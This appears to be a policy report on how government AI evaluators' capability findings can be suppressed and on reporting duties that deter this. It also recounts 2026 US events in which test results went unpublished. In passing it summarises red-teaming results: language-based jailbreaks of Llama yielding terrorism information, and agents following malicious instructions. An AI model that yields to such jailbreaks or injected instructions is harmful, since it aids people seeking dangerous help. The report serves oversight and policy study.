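# Requiring AI evaluators' findings to be published and reported to legislatures

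## Who tests AI models for governments, and how a finding can be suppressed

A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK evaluator is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

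A capability finding is an evaluator's written conclusion about a model's abilities. An adverse finding is a capability finding that would justify delaying, restricting or halting the model, and some officials will find it unwelcome. Suppression means withholding, delaying or altering a finding because of its consequences rather than its quality. A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give findings to the public, a legislature or an inspector general by a set time. It is one way to make suppression harder.

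*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the UK government's testing body, gives two reasons for governments to test AI models even though developers test their own. Companies' safety research has no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. That sensitivity also gives a government a ready argument for keeping the results of those tests secret.

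### One test, from access to written finding

Neither evaluator has the legal power to demand a model, so testing requires the developer's consent. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI examine models before and after public release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. With safeguards in place, a commercial model will normally refuse to write malware, and the test would measure only how well it refuses.

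British access works similarly. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces proceedings from June 2026 in which a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organizations with pre-release access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the US company Anthropic.

The staff then decide what to test. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists cyber, chemistry and biology as three areas that matter for national security. In cyber, evaluators test whether a model can find software flaws, write code that exploits them and automate the steps of an attack. In biology, they test abilities such as predicting and designing molecules. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

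Much of the work consists of running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers that evaluators can score. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine used questions that developers could not have used in training, because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well. On one set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek's model scored 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI concluded from the full results that the Chinese model trailed the leading US models by about eight months.

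That conclusion is the capability finding, and it depends on judgment as well as the scores. Someone chose the nine benchmarks, the models to compare and the method for converting percentages into months. People can honestly disagree about each choice, so an official who later proposes a change of wording may be doing so in good faith.

An adverse finding also requires that the model has crossed a danger threshold. This is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model warrants extra safeguards, restricted access or a halt. For example, the threshold might be that the model enables a person with a basic science degree to produce a known pathogen. The evaluator judges whether the evidence puts the model above or below the threshold.

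Governments do not always publish their thresholds. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a system's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of voluntary early access, but crossing the threshold does not automatically restrict the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the National Security Agency as the lead for the benchmarking, along with cyber, defense and White House science officials. It does not list CAISI's parent agency. If the benchmarks stay secret, an outsider who obtained a model's scores still could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

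The last step is the written finding, which usually goes to the developer and other agencies. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service notes. British findings sometimes become public because the tested company chooses to publish them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the AI Security Institute found, and none from CAISI.

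### Why an adverse finding creates pressure

Suppose an evaluator concludes that the newest model from its country's leading AI company can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If the government acts, the company loses months of sales while competitors, including foreign ones, keep selling. Investors and businesses that planned around the launch complain, and ministers who promised to win an international race must explain why they are slowing their own side. If the finding is public and the government does not act, those ministers will be held responsible for whatever happens next. They can avoid both problems if nobody sees the finding.

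The evaluator's place in government can make this problem worse. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and Transformer says this conflict has led some lawmakers to consider moving it elsewhere. The commerce secretary has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, so it has to stay on good terms with companies whose models it may have to report problems with. Access is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a finding can decline the next test.

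Pressure does not always favor the company. A government that has quarreled with a developer may welcome an adverse finding about it, or want one stronger than the evidence supports. Officials in Washington had no obvious reason to hide the report that DeepSeek was eight months behind, so its publication is weak evidence of how they would treat an adverse finding on an American model. The strongest models the British institute tests are mostly American, so an adverse finding costs Britain less in lost sales, but the institute could still lose its access, or the government could lose some goodwill in Washington.

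### Six forms of suppression

Officials can interfere at almost any point between access and publication. The cases below are hypothetical.

- Withholding: an evaluator reports that a model can disable hospital networks, and the department files the report and tells nobody outside government.
- Delay: the evaluator finishes in March, the company launches in April, and the department completes its "final review" in September.
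- Rewriting: a press officer changes "exceeds the threshold for biological weapons assistance" to "performs strongly on biology tasks".
- Classification: an official marks a 60-page report secret, although only two pages describe anything an attacker could use.
- Removing the staff: a minister transfers the lead biologist the week after she signs an adverse finding, and her successor starts the analysis again.
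- Never running the test: the director strikes biology from next year's plan, so nobody writes a finding about it at all.

The last of these, narrowing the scope, is the hardest to catch because it leaves no document to leak, request or subpoena.

Most of these acts also have innocent versions. A department should withhold the steps for making a pathogen, and it should hold back a report for two weeks if someone discovers a scoring error. A good editor will change a sentence that overstates the data. Evaluators leave for better jobs, and a director with a small budget has to drop some work. Only the motive separates suppression from ordinary management, and outsiders can't see the motive, so a rule against suppression itself would be very hard to enforce. Reporting duties avoid this problem by regulating whether a report exists, when it arrived and who received it, all of which people can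 observe.

### What a device might protect

The six forms of suppression affect different things. Withholding, delay, rewriting and classification keep a finding that has already been written from reaching the right people on time or intact. Removing staff threatens the posts of the director and of the people who sign findings. Dropping a test restricts the evaluator's freedom to choose tests.

A law can protect evaluators' findings, their jobs or their choice of tests without protecting the other two. It might require a department to publish every finding within 30 days but let it dismiss the authors afterwards. It might protect scientists' jobs but let the department keep their reports secret. Even where staff are secure and findings are published promptly, officials might still tell an evaluator to test models on software engineering and not on weapons. The protections also depend on one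 another over time, since people who expect to lose their jobs write milder findings and propose less contentious tests. Anyone judging a reporting duty should therefore check all three protections separately.

Four devices come up most often in proposals to protect evaluators. They differ first of all in who learns what.

| Device | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
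| Public release | Everyone, including voters, investors, rival companies and foreign governments | The finding, minus whatever is too dangerous to print |
| Report to a legislature | Members of named committees and their staff | The finding, sometimes with a classified annex, a secret part attached to an open main text |
| Inspector general | An official inside the agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress | Complaints and internal records, from which the inspector general writes a separate report |
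| Published dissent | Everyone who reads the official finding | A signed disagreement by a member of the evaluating staff, released alongside it |

The size of a disclosure's audience is a poor guide to its usefulness. A committee of thirty legislators can read material that would be reckless to post online, and it can cut a budget or call the director to testify. The public can't directly do either, but it is much harder to persuade everyone to keep quiet. An inspector general sees drafts and emails that the other recipients never will, and so has the best chance of establishing why a finding was suppressed, though Britain has no exact counterpart to this American institution. Of the four channels, only a dissent starts with the evaluators, so it can show how their findings were rewritten, but it is risky for whoever signs it.

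### The legal position in December 2026

No statute appears to create CAISI or set out its duties. The Commerce Department established it as the US AI Safety Institute following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, but the institute survived with a new name and new instructions from the commerce secretary. Its existence therefore depends on the secretary's willingness to keep it. Congress does fund it, with up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill does not seem to have become law.

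The executive branch alone chooses CAISI's director. No statute requires a Senate vote on the appointment, sets a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director after four days, and his successor resigned in July. NIST's director was to run CAISI until the Commerce Department named a replacement (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent head in November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The chain of command has also become less clear. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

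No law specifically requires CAISI to publish its findings, so the administration was able to stop its public reports in June 2026 without asking Congress. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it is a weak substitute for a reporting duty because a requester must know enough to ask, and the Act exempts properly classified material, confidential business information and much internal advice. Agencies and companies are also free to ignore the findings they receive.

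The British position is formally similar. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organization within the science department, and no Act of Parliament establishes it. In July 2025, the science secretary was asked whether he would give it statutory powers. A junior minister replied on his behalf that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister took the same position in April 2026 and described the institute's role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The King's Speech the following month, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

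The institute's director holds a post inside the department, and no Act sets the terms of the appointment or gives Parliament a vote on it. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the institute was led by an interim director, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. In practice, the institute carries more weight than CAISI. By Transformer's count it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A minister told a committee of the UK Parliament that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, so its findings can reach a body with legal powers.

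Britain has no specific duty to publish either, and its freedom of information law has similar exemptions for national security, commercial interests and policymaking. The founding document mentions "publicly accountable evaluations", but this is a statement of policy that a minister could drop without a vote in Parliament.

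## When making suppression visible deters it

The main argument for a reporting duty is that it deters suppression. The duty sets a date when outsiders expect a report. If none arrives, they ask questions, and an official who foresees this will release the finding rather than suppress it. Whether this works depends on the official's other options and on how outsiders react. Two small models show where the argument holds and where it fails. All their numbers are fictitious, so they show the direction in which a rule pushes people, but not the size of the effect in any real government.

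### An official's choice

Suppose an evaluator delivers an adverse finding and one official decides what happens to it. Silence brings the official a gain, G, because the company launches on time and no minister has to explain a delay. There is a chance, p, that somebody notices the silence, and a political cost, C, if they do, such as a hostile hearing or a lost job. An official who cares about nothing else withholds the finding when

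G > p × C

Suppose an official gains 10 by withholding a finding and loses 20 if outsiders notice. If the chance of notice is 0.2, the expected loss is 4, which is less than the gain, so the official withholds. Now suppose a law requires a report within 30 days and many people know the date. The chance of notice rises to 0.9 and the expected loss to 18, so the official releases the finding. The official switches once the chance of notice passes 0.5. If exposure also wipes out the gain, because the company has to pull the model anyway, the threshold falls to one in three.

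So far deterrence works, but the official has had only two options. Suppose the law also allows classification, which lowers the official's payoff by 6 because someone must sign the decision, and colleagues with security clearances will read the finding and may object.

| Option | Expected cost when p = 0.2 | Expected cost when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold without authority | 4 | 18 |
| Classify lawfully | 6 | 6 |
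| Release | 10 | 10 |

With the duty in place, the official classifies the finding, and the public learns no more than it did before. The duty still achieves something because a classified finding stays on file and cleared officials can act on it. To get the finding published, though, a legislature would have to raise the cost of classifying above 10, perhaps by requiring approval from someone outside the department, or lower the cost of release. Automatic publication might lower the cost of release, since an official could then tell an angry company that the statute left no choice.

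The official can also avoid the problem by not testing, a choice made before anyone knows the result. Suppose 30% of tests produce adverse findings. Without a duty, the official loses 4 from an adverse finding, so the average loss from running a test is 1.2. The average loss is 3 under a strict duty that rules out classification and 1.8 under a duty that allows it. Suppose also that the official loses 2 by leaving a subject untested, because a few specialists notice the gap. The official then runs the test if there is no duty or if the duty allows classification, but not under the strict duty. Ruling out classification can therefore leave the government itself knowing less.

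This result depends on the numbers. If a favorable finding earns the official good publicity worth 2, a 70% chance of one is worth 1.4, so the expected loss under the strict duty falls to 1.6 and the test goes ahead. But if the official thinks a particular model has a 60% chance of an adverse result, the expected loss is 5.2 even with the good publicity, and the official drops the test. A strict duty thus discourages testing most for the models that most need it. Officials who want to know whether a model is dangerous will test it regardless, but this calculation doesn't account for them.

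### Who does the noticing

The chance of notice, p, depends on people who look for missing findings and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) gives the standard account of how a legislature can rely on them. Congress can supervise agencies by "police patrol", looking for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. Or it can rely on "fire alarms", which MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes as a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch agencies for Congress. It then responds when they complain. Patrols use much more of Congress's resources than alarms do. A legislature that seems to be doing nothing may still have control, since agencies that expect complaints will behave better in advance.

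Fire alarms are hard to apply to AI testing because the people endangered by a suppressed finding don't know that it exists, whereas someone wrongly refused a benefit knows and has reason to complain. The developer often does know about the finding, but has no reason to complain that it was suppressed. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe a related bias analyzed by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which students complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. Likewise, a developer will complain to Congress about a finding that is too harsh but not about one that is too lenient. If developers make most of the complaints, an evaluator that wants to avoid complaints will learn to be lenient.

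Other people could raise the alarm, but legislators need a reason to believe them. In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, Bawn (1994) points out that the groups who sound alarms are by definition affected by the decision, so their reports may not be credible. Drawing on a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, she lists sources that are easier to trust: those who give something up by speaking, those who would be punished for lying, and those known to share the legislature's goals. A rival company has the expertise to spot a suspicious gap, but it also profits from a competitor's delay. A safety group that favors restrictions on every model will find it hard to persuade legislators that this one is a special case. Evaluators who risk their careers by objecting fit the first description, so legislators have more reason to listen to them.

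Even a credible source can raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon discuss a study of appeals courts in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention. They also find that when election challengers accuse incumbents, voters benefit only if they can check the accusation with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call it fake. Anyone can check whether a report due on March 1 has appeared, but checking whether an editor softened its conclusion requires the earlier draft and enough expertise to compare the two. Reporting duties are therefore much better at exposing a missing finding than a weakened one.

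Someone must also respond when suppression comes to light. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that legal procedures reduce but don't remove the need for individual legislators to step in, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator has stepped in. When there are several overseers, each can leave the job to another. Gailmard (2002) models this and finds that oversight can be too low for the overseers' own collective good. The shortfall becomes more likely as they care more about oversight and as their tools for it improve. A duty to report to "Congress" would run into this problem, so it would be safer to name the committee that must reply.

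### What readers can infer from silence

A gap in the record deters nobody unless readers draw a conclusion from it. In the simplest theory, they assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may not lie but can say as little as he likes, and buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. Since he gains nothing by being vague, he states the true number.

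Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, and more of them reveal theirs. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has no reason to reveal them.

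*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. He conceals something only if the buyer's estimate will then be at least as high as the truth. But a buyer who knows this can't overestimate on average, so the estimate must always equal the truth. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

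If Grossman's and Milgrom's result held for a government evaluator, a reporting duty would be almost unnecessary. A department with a favorable finding would publish it, readers would take silence to mean the finding was bad, and officials would gain nothing by hiding the rest. Grossman chose his assumptions to ask what a law requiring disclosure adds to a law against lying, and under those assumptions the seller discloses voluntarily. The case for a reporting duty therefore rests on how real conditions differ from Grossman's and Milgrom's. Most importantly, they assume that the audience knows the information exists. Milgrom states that his buyer can detect concealment, and he leaves open what happens when the amount of data is uncertain.

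Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models disclosure by company managers. As Smith explains the model, a manager sometimes has no news and can't prove it, so investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding something. Managers with bad news therefore keep quiet and get the benefit of the doubt.

The same problem arises with AI tests, as a simple model of the reader shows. Suppose that 30% of tests produce adverse findings, and that officials publish every favorable finding and withhold every adverse one. If readers know that a test took place, silence means an adverse finding with certainty. If they think there was only a 50% chance of a test, silence could mean either of two things. There was no test (50%), or there was a test and it went badly (half of 30%, or 15%). Silence therefore has a total chance of 65%, and the chance that it hides an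 adverse finding is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. In general, where q is the chance that a test took place and a is the share of tests with adverse findings, the chance is

q × a / (1 − q + q × a)

| Readers' estimate of the chance that a test took place | Chance that silence hides an adverse finding |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even when readers are 90% sure that a test took place, they still see more than one chance in four that a silent official is innocent. Their doubt also encourages concealment. In Dye's model, the more likely it is that the manager knows nothing, the more bad news an informed manager will hide. Outsiders currently have little basis for estimating how likely a US test was. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported in August that the White House had disclosed neither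 the testing metrics nor the date when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The argument for a test register

A test register is a public list of the tests that an evaluator has begun and finished, without their results. In the reader's model, it raises the chance that silence about a listed test means an adverse finding was withheld from 23% to 100%. Because it reveals nothing about any AI system's abilities, it is a low-risk measure for a government that worries about publishing dangerous details.

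The register has to list each test when it begins. Otherwise an official can cancel a test when the early scores look bad, without leaving a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar trick among hedge funds. Investors don't know how long a new fund traded before it opened to them, so a manager with poor early returns can present a shorter record. An evaluator could likewise run a test five times and count only the last two. Recording the start date of each run would prevent this. Dates also help readers judge whether a finding is out of date, which matters because developers change their models often. In the model from *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), people pay to certify the age of their information only when it is fresh, so readers should suspect that an undated finding is old.

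The 100% figure holds only if officials publish every favorable finding. If they hold back 20% of favorable findings for good reasons, such as protecting a company's trade secrets, silence about a listed test means an adverse finding in 0.30/0.44 of cases, or about 68%. A register works better if the law also sets a deadline for each result and requires a stated reason for missing it. If officials publish nothing, readers can infer only the usual 30% chance of an adverse finding. A department can therefore keep readers from inferring bad results by withholding favorable findings too, though it loses the good publicity. CAISI's general halt to public reports in June 2026 makes silence about any single model uninformative for the same reason.

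A register would also make it riskier for an official to classify a finding, because anyone could see, for example, that a biology test ended in March and that no result followed. Leaving a subject untested would be riskier too, since the gap would appear on the list. But the register would give the official a reason not to start a test, because they would then have to publish a result or arouse suspicion by withholding it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether specialists and journalists check the register for what is missing.

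Developers might also object. Access is voluntary, and a company might refuse a test if readers will treat any delay as proof that its model is dangerous. Listing an unreleased model by name would also alert competitors. The evaluator could avoid this by listing the model under a code until launch, but the company might still fear how readers would interpret a delay. Only a legal power to demand access would completely remove the risk of refusal.

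### Audiences that do not react

Even with a perfect register, readers might not be as skeptical as the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which some players held private information and could choose whether to reveal it. These players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players also predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and they withheld more when they expected less skepticism. Readers of AI findings are unlikely to get repeated feedback, because the public may never learn what a missing report contained.

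Readers may also have good reason to hesitate, since silence can have innocent causes. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) builds a general theory in which disclosure costs the sender an amount that only the sender knows. Dye's model is the special case in which that cost is either zero or infinite. For an official, the cost might be embarrassment, or it might be real danger because the report would help someone make a pathogen. Readers see the same silence in both cases, so an embarrassed official can appear prudent. The theory also allows a negative cost, as when a reporting duty penalizes the sender for staying silent.

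The theory allows for some bad news to be disclosed. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in company managers' earnings forecasts. Smith suggests that managers may disclose bad news to build a reputation for candor, or because investors might sue them for disclosing it late. Officials can earn a reputation for candor too, but investors can't sue a department over a late capability finding, so a government would probably be less forthcoming than companies are.

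The audience's options matter as much as its beliefs. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that full disclosure can fail when the audience chooses among a few actions, as a policymaker often does. Suppose a committee opens an inquiry only if it thinks an adverse finding is more likely than not. At 23% it won't open one, so an official can tolerate that level of suspicion. The 68% that a register produces would trigger an inquiry.

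Readers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a few pieces of data and found that the salesman reports the most favorable ones. Similarly, a press release about a nine-benchmark evaluation could quote only three scores, and readers should then assume that the other six are no better than the worst of the three. A reporting duty could require every score to appear, but that won't help people who read only the summary.

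Greater visibility can also distort decisions when the audience does care. Cameron and Gordon warn that when voters can see what politicians do but not the results, politicians may choose popular actions they know are useless. A minister facing a frightening headline might halt a model for show, or pick the remedy that sounds toughest over the one that reduces the danger.

Making suppression visible doesn't deter it when the audience doesn't care about the finding or would rather not know. Milgrom noticed that his game has an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. He set it aside because a buyer would be foolish to ignore precise information about a purchase. In politics, people may have reasons to ignore a finding. Legislators may belong to the party that promised to win the AI race, and voters may have their pensions in technology shares. In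 the model of the official's choice, such an audience lowers C. If C falls from 20 to 8, the official loses less from certain exposure than the 10 gained from silence. The official can then withhold the finding openly, and a stronger reporting duty wouldn't help because exposure is already certain.

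## How US test results stopped being published in 2026

The Trump administration stopped CAISI's public reports in June 2026, and the press reported the halt within a week. It is the most direct case so far of a government withholding AI test results with the public's knowledge. Official documents and named spokespeople confirm many of the events around it. The explanations for the halt come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of their accounts conflict.

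### A report that nobody released

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make commercial AI systems break their own rules, an exercise called red teaming. NIST ran it with a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes an August 2025 Wired article about the exercise. The teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards of products from Meta and three smaller companies. For example, Meta's Llama model would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. NIST didn't publish the teams' finished report.

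Two sources with direct knowledge support this outline. In a web post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report never came out and points readers to the date, January 2025, the month the administration changed. The organizers describe the same exercise in Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, but do not list the 139 findings. They attribute the exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thank colleagues at NIST in the acknowledgements.

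The explanations for why the report was held back come from anonymous sources. Several people told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected political resistance to the report's material on diversity. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. If the first account is right, officials suppressed the report because of what they expected the new administration to want, so there may never have been an order to leak. The public learned about the report roughly seven months later, and only because participants talked to a journalist.

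### What CAISI had published

CAISI's own reports came out with more publicity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first major one in September 2025. That report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four named American models on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates". CAISI published two more evaluations before the halt, both of Chinese models.

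| Released | Model | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models on performance, cost and security; agents built on the most secure one were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI | The most capable Chinese model when it came out, but behind the leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models, but cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |

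These were serious evaluations and not only advertisements for American products. In the May report, CAISI included the cost comparison that favored DeepSeek and said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance. Still, CAISI reported in all three that American companies were ahead.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the closest thing CAISI had to an instruction to publish. The plan's wording, quoted in a letter by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), was that CAISI should publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", on censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST described this more strongly, as directing CAISI to publish the evaluations. The passage doesn't cover American models. Publishing on those had also been voluntary under President Biden, when CAISI's predecessor publicly reported a joint pre-deployment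 test with the UK institute.

Some accounts of the halt greatly overstate how many evaluations CAISI had published. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) puts the number at more than 40, but NIST's May 2026 announcement gives that as the number completed. If the three in the table were the only ones published, the public had seen fewer than one in ten. CAISI was already keeping any findings about unreleased models secret before the halt.

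### A removed director and a deleted page

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a department official said it had decided on someone else, and that her sources said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

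Other accounts say Burns was dismissed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. In February the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). No account links Burns's removal to a test result, but it showed the staff that the White House could replace their director within days, and that having worked for a particular company might be enough reason to do so.

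By May 11, six days after the Commerce Department announced its latest testing agreements, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House answered Reuters' questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes the deletion as part of a fight among the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to the industry over who would regulate AI. The deletion hid no findings, and the announcement's text survives, but the page was the public source for the number of evaluations CAISI had completed.

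### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Its third section sets up the classified testing process. The order gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, 60 days to build the benchmarks and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

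The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, along with the president's science adviser, the civilian cyber agency's director and defense officials. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, has a right to be consulted on the section as a whole, but not specifically on this determination. NIST, which has the most experience testing AI models for the government, is therefore not guaranteed a say over the threshold.

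A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the 30 days of voluntary access come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organizations that the government and the developer choose together to receive it early. The access can therefore end well before the public launch. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center. The order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance, and it does not say what happens if the tests are unfinished when the 30 days run out.

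The order gives outsiders very little information. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The government's access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", so a developer could make silence a condition of testing. The order doesn't require anyone to publish findings, report them to Congress or complete them by a set date. The benchmarking covers only cyber abilities, not biological or chemical weapons. The order also doesn't mention CAISI or direct it to stop publishing.

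### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal first reported that instruction on June 9, citing unnamed sources who said administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. The sources named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. No written instruction has become public. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government, and Transformer's sources said in July that it was still doing so.

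Officials reportedly stopped publishing the results because they worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They haven't set out the argument in public, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a published finding shows that one model writes working attack code better than any other, criminals learn which model to steal or trick. Detailed scores might also help a foreign government guess what the classified benchmarks measure. The administration was designing a secret testing process, so it had good reason to hold back cyber results until it had decided which were safe to release. Concern about Mythos reached well beyond the security agencies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the White House chief of staff about the model's possible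 effect on the financial sector.

The instruction went further than this argument requires, however, because it covered CAISI's reports in general, including their mathematics scores and price comparisons. Officials could have withheld the cyber chapters and published the rest.

A dispute over which part of government does the work may explain the halt as well as security concerns do. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and an agency that loses a responsibility often loses the ability to speak publicly about it. There is less evidence that officials wanted to protect American companies. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is inconsistent with trying to protect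 an American company.

That dispute also showed that a company could still describe CAISI's test results when CAISI couldn't. When the department lifted the restrictions after about two weeks, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Under the halt, CAISI couldn't publish the tests behind that statement. The public heard the favorable finding because the tested company chose to repeat it, much as Milgrom's salesman reveals the data that help him. The company would not have had the same incentive to repeat an unfavorable finding.

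### Rivals and American models

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website on July 23, six weeks after the reported halt. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier. The evaluators gave the model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never used one to take full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

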